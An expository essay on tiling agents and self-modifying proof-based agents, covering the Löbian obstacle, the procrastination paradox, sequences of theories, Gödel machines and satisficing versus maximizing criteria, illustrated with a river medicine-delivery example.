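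Bad luck can lower the standard that an action must meet. For example, a fallback worth 0.53 before anyone reads the gauge is worth only 0.5 once the gauge shows high water. Approved handovers only ensure that the standard does not fall *on average*, as the parent calculates it. This resembles the martingale proposal, which required a quantity whose expected value never declines. Here the quantity is the fallback's expected utility, and the soundness of the successor's theory is still an assumption.

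If each program in a series is proven at least as good as the one before it, the last is at least as good as the first. Small declines can add up, however, when "no worse" means only "not noticeably worse". If each update may be worse than the last by up to 0.01, twenty updates may add up to a decline of 0.2. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Feng and colleagues on medical prediction models, which can deteriorate in this way as their makers update them, a problem known as bio-creep. Wu and colleagues, who use statistical tests instead of proofs, require evidence that each new version is strictly better than the current one, and they limit the chance of ever accepting one that isn't.

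### When the fallback is poor

An agent with a poor fallback can take poor actions even when its verifier works correctly. If the fallback is worth 0.05, the agent may take an action worth 0.06 when one worth 0.9 is available.

The criterion excludes nothing when the fallback has the lowest possible expected utility. Suppose the river agent's utility function counts only the medicine that arrives, and its fallback is to do nothing, which has an expected utility of 0. No action can have a lower expected utility, because the amount of medicine that arrives can't be negative. The theory can prove this in a line or two. The suggester could attach that proof to a proposal to burn the ferry, and the verifier would have to accept it.

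"Do nothing" is therefore a safe fallback only if the utility function places disasters below inaction. A designer could, for example, give inaction a value of 0.5 and reserve lower values for harm and higher values for delivering medicine. To approve burning the ferry, the agent would then have to prove that the action's expected utility is at least 0.5, and a sound theory cannot prove that if it is false.

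The agent takes the fallback whenever it lacks a proof, and no proof system is strong enough to prevent this entirely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that lets one program replace another only if the replacement is proven to be an improvement. If the proof system is sound, the gate accepts only improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. In the paper's simplest example, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Proving that a new program is an improvement requires proving that the old one scores 0. If the old program never stops, running it can never show that it scores 0, and for any fixed proof system there are programs that never stop but that the system cannot prove never stop.

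Their result is about strict improvement, but the same reasoning applies to "no worse than". A program that scores 0 is no worse than a fallback that also scores 0, but proving this requires proving that the fallback scores 0, which may again be impossible. There will therefore always be some acceptable actions that the agent can't prove acceptable. How much it loses by this depends on the fallback. The river agent, for example, can fail to find a proof and still deliver most of the medicine by ferry.

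A designer who wants the best possible fallback still has to write it as a program that runs and does something sensible after every observation, whereas the utility function can remain a definition that nobody evaluates. The fallback could be for the agent to remain the same agent, with its suggester still searching, but this creates a difficulty of its own.

### What the definition of expected utility has to contain

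The proof takes the functions EU and EU′ as given. This is a large assumption because, as Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge, EU contains essentially all of the agent's model of its environment. The river agent's EU would have to cover the river, the ferry, the effect of heat on medicine and the behavior of any successor the agent might build.

Researchers have tried to work out the details for Botworld, a much simpler, simulated world in which robots on a grid can build, inspect, program and destroy one another. Soares argues that an agent that knows Botworld's rules well enough could prove that a handover there will work. Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build such an agent with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof. They found that the suggester's proof had to include an internal copy of Botworld, a definition of utility for its games, and the logical machinery for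 trusting a successor. In 2017 they estimated that the agent would take four more person-years, on top of the more than twenty-five that had gone into the tools it needed. Two years later Kumar described the attempt to prove a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking (Creighton, 2019, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*).

Kumar also said in that interview that the technical problem of building a safe agent is largely independent of what "safe" means. The derivation supports this, because it holds for any function EU. Researchers can therefore study successors without first settling questions of value, but the derivation also holds for a function that rewards the wrong things.

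EU is also hard to define, even for someone who knows exactly what they value, because the criterion compares two actions and the agent will take only one of them. If the suggester succeeds with an action other than *f*(*o*), then EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)) is the value of something that never happens, and the definition has to specify what *would* have followed from it. Soares's causal-graph version does this with an operation called *do*, which sets the agent's action to a chosen value and leaves everything that the action doesn't influence unchanged. But Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the standard ways of formalizing such counterfactuals don't yield an ideal decision procedure, and that it isn't even obvious which actions are available.

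The *do* operation can go wrong. Suppose a second station on the river runs the same program as the first and reads the same gauge. When the first station considers sending its boat, *do* changes only that station's action. The agent might then prove that its boat is at least as good as the porter, assuming that the second station will send a porter. But two copies of one program do the same thing when they receive the same input, so both stations will send boats, which may collide in the narrow channel. The proof would be valid, but it would rely on a faulty definition of EU.

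A definition can also be wrong in a way that gets worse with each generation. Moser and colleagues construct a case in which an evaluator scores programs by how many tasks they solve within a time limit, while what matters is how many they can solve at all. The first program can solve all twenty tasks but takes too long on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough at one more task but unable to solve another. After ten updates, its score has risen to 10, but it can solve only ten of the tasks. An agent that used this score as its utility could prove at every step that the new program was no worse than the old one. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

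## The limit on trust that remains under both criteria

An agent that accepts good-enough actions still faces the Löbian obstacle. Both approvals so far assume that the parent's theory T proves the soundness schema of the successor's theory S. Löb's theorem rules this out if parent and successor share one consistent theory.

Suppose both river agents use ZFC. The parent can't prove that its successor never does worse than the ferry, so its argument for the handover fails. The parent therefore sends the porter, worth 0.50, although the handover is worth at least 0.53. The argument also fails when the successor is an exact copy of the parent, so the parent can't even use it to justify continuing unchanged.

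### Adding the missing axiom

The obvious repair, adding the soundness schema to the agent's axioms, does not work. Gödel's method of self-reference lets us write down a theory that extends ZFC and contains the soundness schema for itself. But this theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

A designer might hope to add only the sentence that the river agent needs:

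> For every *o′* and *a′*: if T proves that EU′(*o′*, *a′*) ≥ EU′(*o′*, *f′*(*o′*)), then EU′(*o′*, *a′*) ≥ EU′(*o′*, *f′*(*o′*)).

This also fails. Let φ be the claim that the inequality holds for every observation and every action. If T proves φ, it also proves the inequality for each particular pair. The added sentence then implies that the inequality is true for each pair, so φ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem T proves φ. T therefore proves that every action is at least as good as the one the new fallback prescribes. Fallenstein and Soares remark that this would make the new fallback "the worst of all possible policies".

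A suggester could then attach a valid proof in T to a proposal to burn the ferry, and the verifier would accept it without making any mistake. With a similar axiom, the register agent would have a proof that writing 3 and 5 leads to G or ∅, and it would lose $1,000.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy model in which the same thing happens without any new axiom. A program X answers one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. The model assumes X can always find out whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence. If X accepts only programs that Peano arithmetic proves to be winners, it refuses a copy of itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

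Suppose X instead accepts Y whenever Peano arithmetic proves the statement φ, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts its own copies, but it also accepts every loser. We can reconstruct the reason from Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic proves φ, then X accepts Y. Winners accept only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, which makes φ true. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ itself, whatever program Y is.

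A third rule works. X accepts Y only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X, where losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two means accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. X accepts its own copies, because no program loses in fewer steps than itself. Someone outside X who trusts Peano arithmetic can also show that X is a winner. X can't lose in one step, so neither can any program it accepts, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on. X itself proves only that its successor is no closer to losing, not that X is a winner. Löb's theorem therefore blocks one way of approving a successor, but some comparisons avoid this obstacle.

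### The agent that never presses the button

Too much trust can also lead an agent to put off its task forever. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only task is to press a button, at any time. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same situation one step later with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button. This is called the *procrastination paradox*.

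Suppose the agent's fallback is to press the button, which has utility 1. Waiting meets the first condition for approving a successor with a fallback, because it is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth. It meets the second because the next fallback is the same as the present one, and so just as good. If the agent also trusts its later self never to do worse than the fallback, which is the third condition, it can prove that waiting is worth at least 1, and the criterion permits waiting. But if the agent always waits, the first condition only requires the value of waiting to equal itself, which is true of any number.

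A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares this to an induction with no base case. Each agent relies on the next, and none has to act. A deadline would supply the base case. If the button stopped working after ten steps, the tenth agent would have to press it, and the nine before it would have been right to wait.

Another commenter finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because many ways of reasoning fail when the future is infinite and because such situations seem unlikely to arise. Someone replies that even with an infinite future, a person sees at once that the button has to be pressed now, and that a theory of reliable reasoning should be able to explain this.

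An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button, because it can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing and so follows its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. But the protection is indiscriminate, since the same missing step in the proof also leaves the river agent with its porter.

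The paradox can arise even in consistent theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the full soundness schema of the next. GreaterWrong calls the construction Marcello's Waterfall and notes that an agent using it will put off its goal forever. Fallenstein writes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound. A theory can be both because, however long the agent has waited, it might still press the button later, so no observation refutes "the agent will press the button at some time". *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the same dilemma, in which the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination. Versions of the paradox also affect some systems that use probabilities instead of proofs.

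### Theories of decreasing strength

The simplest partial remedy gives each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema of Tₙ. These theories are all consistent if there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC can't prove it exists. Mathematicians usually assume one to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another by the same argument. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but any starting point allows only finitely many. An agent that uses T₇ can't justify a successor that also uses T₇, even if the successor's code is identical to its own.

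The countdown does prevent endless procrastination. An agent that starts with T₇ may leave the button to a successor with T₆, and so on, but the agent with T₀ can't justify waiting and presses the button.

### A sequence that never runs out

Fallenstein's note, which reports work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, gives up some trust to avoid the countdown. It defines an endless sequence of theories, each consisting of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom:

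> Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + "if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic can prove for any particular *n*, by decoding it and checking, that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each theory can therefore prove that the next is consistent. But Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement that no *n* encodes such a proof, because that would prove ZFC consistent. Without that general statement, Löb's theorem does not make the theories in the sequence inconsistent.

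To show that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein first reasons inside ZFC. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let *n* be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The "if" part of Tₙ's extra axiom is then false, so the axiom adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, so it also proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

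If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. Each later theory is consistent because its predecessor proves that it is, and the predecessor would itself be inconsistent if it proved this falsely. Every extra axiom is therefore true, so the theories are sound.

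Consistency is enough to justify trust in statements of one form: "every number has this checkable property". Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves such a statement and it is false. Then some number is a counterexample, and Peano arithmetic can confirm this by calculation, so Tₙ₊₁ would prove both the statement and its negation. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so an agent using Tₙ can conclude that the statement is true.

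"Do not destroy the world" has the required form if the world is computable, because it means that the world still exists at every time *t*, but "Press the button at some time" lacks that form because no single calculation could show it to be false. The argument for endless waiting therefore cannot use the trust step.

Each of these theories lacks some theorems of the one before it, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ doesn't. But from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, so the agent doesn't run out of levels.

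Logicians have since found limits to this kind of remedy. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the theorem that such a sequence of sound theories exists. A sequence also exists in which each theory proves the next one's 1-consistency, which allows trust in statements of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that this checkable fact holds". But no program can list an endless sequence of theories that are 2-consistent, the next level up, and that each prove the next one's 2-consistency. So no program can list an endless sequence of sound theories that each prove the full soundness schema of the next. Albert Visser constructed a sequence with the full schema, but its theories are only consistent, not 1-consistent. Each proves some false statement of the form "there is a number that passes this check", the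 same form as "there is a step at which the agent presses the button".

### Putting the fallback comparison in the right form

The river agent's criterion compares two expected utilities, and if utility accumulates over an endless future, no finite calculation settles the comparison directly. Fallenstein and Soares get around this by discounting. Let EU(*o*, *a*, *t*) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that action *a* yields *t* steps from now, and let γₜ be the weight of that step, with weights that add up to a finite total. The agent must prove that the weighted sum for its action is at least the weighted sum for its fallback. This is equivalent to a statement about finite calculations:

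> For all *N* and *M*: Σ γₜ × EU(*o*, *a*, *t*) for *t* up to *N*, plus Σ γₜ for *t* after *N*, is at least Σ γₜ × EU(*o*, *f*(*o*), *t*) for *t* up to *M*.

On the left side, the action gets the maximum score for every step after *N*, and on the right side, the fallback gets zero for every step after *M*. Both choices favor the action, so an action at least as good as the fallback passes every test, but one that is even slightly worse fails once *N* and *M* are large enough.

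For example, let the weights be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. Suppose the action yields 0.5 at every step and the fallback yields 0.6, for totals of 1.0 and 1.2. With *N* and *M* both equal to 2, the action still passes, by 1.125 to 1.05. With both equal to 3, it fails, by 1.0625 to 1.125.

If the utilities, the weights and their total are computable rational numbers, the criterion has the form that Fallenstein's theories can handle. Fallenstein and Soares state that an agent with this criterion can approve successors much as before, but omit the details of the proof. EU could previously be any definition in set theory, but now it has to be something a computer could calculate.

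Discounting also removes the incentive to procrastinate. If pressing the button is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so no sound theory proves that waiting is as good as pressing now. But discounting is a substantial assumption about values. A participant in the reflective-oracles discussion asks whether a wonderful civilization that dies after some finite time could be almost as good as one that lasts forever, and with discounting the answer must be yes if that time is long enough.

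### What survives for the two criteria

The result for agents that accept good-enough actions, or actions no worse than a fallback, is therefore conditional:

> Suppose T proves that C(*a*) is true whenever S proves it, for every action *a* open to the successor. If T also proves the necessary facts about the successor's code and surroundings, then T proves C(*b*).

For the design to tile, each theory in the line must have this relation to the next. Decreasing theories provide it for a fixed number of generations and for any criterion the theories can express. Fallenstein's sequence provides it for infinitely many generations, but only for criteria of the form "for all *n*, this checkable fact holds".

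The register agent benefits here from tolerating the null outcome. In a computable world, the claim that the registers never end up in a losing state has the required form, because a single bad state would refute it, but the claim that they will one day hold the right numbers lacks that form. An agent that must only avoid bad results can therefore trust an endless line of successors on this basis. One that must eventually achieve something needs a deadline, a discount or a stronger kind of trust.

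## Demanding proof of improvement over staying the same

A *meliorizer* compares each action with what it is already doing, whereas an agent with a fixed fallback compares each action with a default that someone chose for it. The meliorizer replaces its current plan or program whenever it proves that another has higher expected utility. Nobody has to set a required level of utility or write a default policy, and the standard rises as the agent improves. But the agent's current plan may include looking for a better one, and then the agent has to prove something about its own future reasoning before it can switch.

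### The Gödel machine

The best-known meliorizer is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) describes the machine as running two routines on one computer. A problem solver, which may be mediocre, deals with the outside world, while a proof searcher tries programs that construct proofs, giving short programs more time than long ones. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

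The searcher looks for a candidate program together with a proof of a *target theorem*. This theorem compares two states of the machine that differ in a single bit at some time *t*. If the bit is 1, the machine runs the candidate, and if it is 0, the machine carries on as before:

> *u*(run the candidate at *t*) > *u*(carry on searching at *t*)

The time *t* lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and starting the candidate take time. Once it runs, the candidate may rewrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. It may also rewrite the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that the change is useful under the current utility function. The machine therefore can't adopt a new function just because it assigns enormous rewards.

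### Why Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* is meant to show that the machine does not get stuck at a local optimum by taking the first improvement it finds. The target theorem mentions only one candidate, but it compares switching to that candidate with continuing to search. The utility of continuing already accounts for any candidates the searcher would find later. If a better candidate were worth waiting for, the inequality in the target theorem would be false, and a reliable system of axioms would not prove it.

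Suppose the river agent is a Gödel machine and has found a candidate worth 0.70. If it searches for another hour, a report from upstream will, with probability 0.5, lead it to a candidate worth 0.90. Without the report, the delay spoils medicine and leaves the agent with 0.40. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65, so switching to the first candidate now is better. If the report had a probability of 0.8, waiting would be worth 0.80, and the agent could not use a sound theory to prove that switching now is better than waiting.

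"Globally optimal" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. The agent may accept the candidate worth 0.70 even though it has an even chance of finding a better one within the hour. The candidate is also compared only with what this particular searcher would achieve, so a poor searcher makes the standard easier to meet, just as a poor fallback does. Schmidhuber accordingly describes the optimality as relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy.

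Readers asked what would prevent later rewrites from being destructive. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, replies that the proof of the first rewrite must already take into account every later rewrite it makes possible. This safeguard is hard to reproduce without proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches over self-modifying coding agents and, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes, evaluates them on benchmarks instead of requiring a proof of improvement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that such systems rely on the assumption that a better benchmark score makes an agent's later modifications more promising. Schmidhuber's machine does not need that assumption, because its utility function counts the later modifications directly.

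Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the argument requires the proven inequality to be true, and consistent axioms can still prove false statements. Someone outside the machine who trusts its axioms can assume that what they prove is true and accept the theorem, but the machine cannot prove even that its axioms are consistent.

### A rival that might prove anything

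Fallenstein and Soares asked whether their argument for approving successors would also work for a Gödel machine. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent with a suggester and a verifier, whose fallback is to become another such agent with the same kind of fallback, and so on. Doing nothing counts as rewriting itself into an identical agent.

They found two difficulties. A Gödel machine that wants to become another Gödel machine with the same theory faces the Löbian obstacle. The fallback causes further trouble, even if the proposed rewrite would produce a simple program that never proves anything. With T as the machine's theory, the argument goes as follows:

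1. Before it makes a rewrite, the machine must prove in T that the rewrite has higher expected utility than carrying on.
2. If it carries on, it remains an agent that accepts any rewrite for which it has a proof of improvement in T.
3. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including the target theorem for every rewrite. The suggester might happen to submit such a proof for the best possible rewrite, and the verifier would accept it.
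4. If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot rule out the case in step 3.
5. The machine therefore cannot prove that carrying on would be worth less than the best possible rewrite, and so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

One would normally worry that an inconsistent agent might do something terrible. Here the difficulty is that it might do extremely well by accident. Suppose the river agent can prove that a certain rewrite is worth 0.90, and the best possible rewrite is worth 0.95:

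| Case | Value of carrying on | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| T is consistent, and further search would find little | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| T is inconsistent, and the suggester happens to submit the best rewrite | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Anyone who trusts T will ignore the case where T is inconsistent, but a proof in T has to cover every case that T leaves open. The agent can't dismiss this case as improbable either. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI reflection problem* points out that a Gödel machine averages over possible states of its environment, but not over whether mathematical statements are true. "T is inconsistent" is a mathematical statement, so the machine can't assign it a probability.

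The weakest point is the move from step 4 to step 5. A suggester is a particular program, and if T is consistent, it can prove that this program will find no contradiction in its next thousand steps by working through those steps. A machine with a short enough life could rule out the lucky accident this way, but it would have to carry out the search before deciding whether to allow it. Fallenstein and Soares give the argument in one paragraph, and it is more convincing as a reason why their general proof fails for Gödel machines than as a demonstration that no Gödel machine could ever prove an improvement.

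### Why a fixed fallback is easier to beat

To prove that an action beats a fallback, an agent only needs to find a number that the action's expected utility exceeds and the fallback's does not. This is straightforward when the river agent's fallback is the porter, because the agent can put an upper bound on the porter's value. The porter is worth 0.50 whether or not T is consistent, since walking over a footbridge does not depend on what anyone can prove. The value of doing nothing is usually at least as easy to bound.

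The value of continuing to search has no obvious upper bound below the best possible result, and trusting the searcher more does not provide one. If T is sound, every rewrite the searcher accepts will be a real improvement. The search will therefore not make things worse, but this does not limit how much better it might make them.

If we gave the machine an extra axiom stating that T is consistent, while T still governed what the searcher accepts, the machine could rule out the searcher finding an excellent rewrite by luck through a contradiction in T. But the searcher might still find one by valid reasoning, and the machine would have to prove that it won't, or that the rewrite wouldn't be worth the delay. Fallenstein and Soares do not discuss this variation, but the conclusion follows from Schmidhuber's theorem. A proof of the target theorem guarantees global optimality only because it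 shows that further search isn't worthwhile, and having to show this also makes the proof hard to find.

One participant in *AI reflection problem* infers that a Gödel machine's first rewrite would probably look like a jump straight to the optimal strategy, and wonders whether the machine would ever find that strategy. It might be uncomputable, or the machine's axioms might not be enough to prove it optimal. Another participant adds that the machine couldn't even tentatively adopt RSA, a common encryption method, without a proof that RSA is unbreakable.

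Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments a Gödel machine would never prove a target theorem, but argues that humans face the same limits. People adopt improvements such as RSA encryption without such proofs, however, so the comparison holds only for people who also insist on proof.

### Rewrites that can still pass

The argument does not rule out every rewrite. If the agent proves that an action has an expected utility of exactly 1, the maximum in Fallenstein and Soares's model, the action is at least as good as carrying on, whatever an inconsistent searcher might achieve. Schmidhuber allows for a relaxed Gödel machine, whose target theorem uses ≥ instead of >, and this machine could accept the action.

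The original machine, which requires a strict improvement, could also accept it if waiting meant losing reward. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine gets the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. Its initial problem solver is AIXI(*t,l*), a version of AIXI with limited computing time, which begins with a very long set-up phase that earns no reward. A short proof could show that it is better to stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

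Suppose each press earns 1 point, the most any step can earn, and 1,000 steps remain. Pressing from now on earns 1,000 points. If carrying on means at least one more step without a press, it earns at most 999, even if the searcher then happens to find the best program through a contradiction. The machine can therefore prove a strict improvement without knowing whether T is consistent. But as the participant in *AI reflection problem* observes, the machine has then switched straight to the best strategy without upgrading its proof verifier. Its new program only presses a lever and will never need to approve a successor.

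The relaxed machine can also accept an exact copy of itself without trusting the copy's proofs, because two identical programs in the same situation have the same expected utility. Another participant notes that comparing the new design with the old one avoids some of the difficulties from Löb's theorem. Oddly, though, the machine may accept an agent as a rewrite of itself but reject the same agent as a replacement by any other route.

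Schmidhuber gives an example between these extremes. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief effort, just as it was easy to compare the two boats that differ only in a spare engine. If the faster searcher considers the same proofs in the same order, any lucky accident that would happen to the slow searcher would happen to the fast one sooner, so the inconsistent case need not invalidate the comparison.

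Proving that the two searches correspond is difficult because Schmidhuber's searcher can read the clock and new inputs while it works. The same proof-building program may therefore produce different proofs if it starts at different times, so a faster searcher could miss a rewrite that the slower one would have found. The machine would need axioms that rule this out or show that it doesn't matter, and the argument from inconsistency doesn't show whether it could have them.

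### Saving a thousand people out of seven billion

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised a different objection to meliorizing in 2013. Suppose an asteroid threatens the 7 billion people on Earth, and the agent's current plan saves none of them. If the agent proves that a certain program would save 1,000, it adopts that program because 1,000 is more than none. The choice may be permanent if the new program replaces the whole agent, including the part that looks for better programs.

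This example doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. The agent can prove what it is required to prove, but the requirement is too weak. An agent whose fixed fallback is to do nothing could make the same mistake, since 1,000 survivors are also better than the result of doing nothing. A satisficer that had to save at least a billion people would reject the program, but someone would have to choose that threshold.

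One reply, based on Schmidhuber's theorem, is that a Gödel machine compares the program with continuing to search, not with a plan that saves nobody. Further search might lead to a way of deflecting the asteroid. If searching longer would save more people on average, the target theorem is false, and a machine with sound axioms will not adopt the program that saves 1,000.

This reply has a drawback, which follows from the argument from inconsistency. Suppose the machine next finds a program that would save 6.9 billion people. To adopt it, the machine must prove that continuing to search would save fewer, and it can't rule out that its searcher would find a program that saves all 7 billion. So it may keep searching while the asteroid approaches. A deadline could help. If the last rocket must leave within a minute and checking any further proof takes longer than that, the hardware axioms may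 be enough to prove that no better program could start in time. But the machine would have to find this proof within that minute.

A participant in *AI reflection problem* proposes a two-level design to avoid both adopting too early and never adopting at all. One program, O, acts on the world, though at first it does nothing. A separate program, M, searches for proofs and replaces O whenever it proves that another program would achieve more. M stops only when it proves that the current O is optimal, and it never changes itself.

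If M values O as though O would run unchanged, M has a fixed program to improve on, and its proofs are not about its own reasoning. M would also keep looking for a better program after adopting the one that saves 1,000.

This works only as long as nothing O does can affect M. The proposal's author concedes that O could accidentally destroy the hardware M runs on, because the model treats programs as if they were outside the world. A designer could require M to account for O's effects on M, but a reply suggests that M would then have to reason about itself.

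## Demanding proof that an action is the best available

In the two-program proposal, M goes on searching until it proves that no other program would do better than O. A proof-based maximizer needs a proof of that kind before it acts at all. If A is the set of actions open to it after observation *o*, it takes an action *a* only if it has proved:

> C(*a*): for every *x* in A, EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *x*)

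If several actions tie for the highest expected utility, the agent may take any of them. If it has no proof that any particular action is optimal, it does nothing.

Theorists often start from this standard. Orseau and Ring, whose framework Fallenstein and Soares adapted, define the best program for an agent as the one with the highest expected total reward among all programs up to a certain length. They argue that people trying to build a general artificial intelligence are aiming for exactly this program. Fallenstein and Soares think the same definition describes the next version that a self-improving agent aims for. But the agents in their own proofs accept any change that they can prove is "in a certain sense, safe", rather than searching for the best program. In their model, a change is safe if it is no worse than the fallback.

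### Why "best" does not pass from successor to parent

Whether an action is good enough depends on its results, and the results of building a successor are the results of the successor's actions. Whether an action is the best available also depends on the alternatives, and a successor has different alternatives from its parent.

Suppose a cart that could carry the medicine leaves by the hill road at noon, and the successor takes over at the river at one o'clock. The successor finds high water and proves that the ferry, worth 0.5, is the best option left. Even if the parent trusts this proof completely, it still doesn't know whether it should have put the medicine on the cart. If both agents had only required an expected utility of at least 0.40, the parent could have used the successor's proof directly to show that its own choice was good enough.

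A maximizer therefore needs a longer argument to approve a successor of its own kind. Neither the 2013 paper nor the 2014 paper gives this argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction. As before, *b* is the action of building the successor, S is the successor's theory, P(∗) is the probability of a breakdown, and *u* is the value of a breakdown. Let *m*(*o′*) be the highest expected utility the successor can achieve after observing *o′*.

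| Line | What T must prove | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whenever the successor acts, it has a proof in S that no other action open to it is better | The successor's code |
| 2 | What S proves about the successor's best action is true | The soundness schema of S |
| 3 | After every *o′*, the successor finds such a proof and acts on it | Facts about the successor's search |
| 4 | EU(*o*, *b*) = P(∗) × *u* + Σ P(*o′*) × *m*(*o′*) | Lines 1 to 3, and how the handover works |
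| 5 | For every *x* in A, this sum is at least EU(*o*, *x*) | Facts about every other action |

Lines 4 and 5 together give C(*b*).

Three of these lines could cause problems. In line 2, the parent has to prove that the successor's conclusions are true, but so do agents with more tolerant criteria. Both papers discuss this Löbian obstacle at length, and it is no harder to overcome for a maximizer than for a satisficer.

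The parent also has to prove that the successor's search will succeed (line 3). The register agent could ignore a failed search because the null outcome satisfied its criterion, but a maximizer can't, because doing nothing is usually worse than some other action open to the parent. If "or the null outcome" were added to the maximizer's criterion, the parent could prove only that its successor will do its best or do nothing, and would still have to show that this prospect is at least as good as sending the cart. The requirement also creates a regress, because the successor needs a proof about all of *its* alternatives, so the parent must prove in advance that the successor will overcome the same difficulty the parent now faces.

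Finally, the parent has to compare the handover with every rival action (line 5), including actions that create other agents. The usual way is to prove an upper bound on each rival's value and show that the handover is worth at least that much. Fallenstein and Soares discuss one such rival, the Gödel machine's own unchanged self, which the machine may be unable to prove consistent. The requirement to compare the handover with every rival, like the loss from a failed search, is part of the reconstruction.

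### A rival worth exactly 0.60

Suppose the river agent is now a maximizer with four options. It can do nothing, send the porter (worth 0.50), send the cart (worth exactly 0.60), or hand over to the successor that will read the gauge. The agent knows the handover is worth at least 0.53, because the successor can fall back on the ferry. The handover is actually worth 0.71, because the successor would find the boatman, but the agent doesn't know that.

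The parent also needs to know how *good* the handover might be. If the successor could achieve the maximum utility of 1 in both low and high water, the handover would be worth:

> 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

So the parent can't prove that the handover is best, because it can only guarantee that the handover is worth at least 0.53, and the cart is worth 0.60. It can't prove that the cart is best either, because the handover might be worth as much as 0.92. It can't send the porter, because the cart is certainly better. The medicine therefore stays on the bank, even though the parent can prove that three of its four options are worth at least 0.50.

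An agent whose fallback is the porter may take either of the actions that the maximizer has to refuse, since 0.60 and 0.53 are both more than 0.50. Changing the value of the cart shows where the two designs differ:

| Value of the cart | What the maximizer may do | What the fallback agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Hand over | Hand over, or send the porter |
| 0.60 | Nothing | Hand over, or send the cart or the porter |
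| 0.95 | Send the cart | Hand over, or send the cart or the porter |

The maximizer cannot prove that any action is best whenever the cart is worth more than 0.53 and less than 0.92. The less the parent knows about what its successor will achieve, the wider this range is.

More investigation could close the gap, but only if the parent learned enough about how the successor would do in low water. Suppose the parent knows that the successor will get exactly 0.5 in high water. The handover then beats the cart if the successor gets more than about 0.72 in low water, and loses to it if the successor gets less. To find out which, the parent would have to work out whether anything as good as the boatman can be found and whether the successor would find it, which means doing the successor's thinking itself.

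This example favors the maximizer, because it lets the successor send the ferry when it has no proof. A successor built exactly to the parent's design would do nothing instead. If undelivered medicine is worth 0, and the parent can't show that the successor's search will succeed, it can count only on the 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 from a breakdown. The parent could then prove only that the handover is worth between 0.02 and 0.92, and almost any other action would block it.

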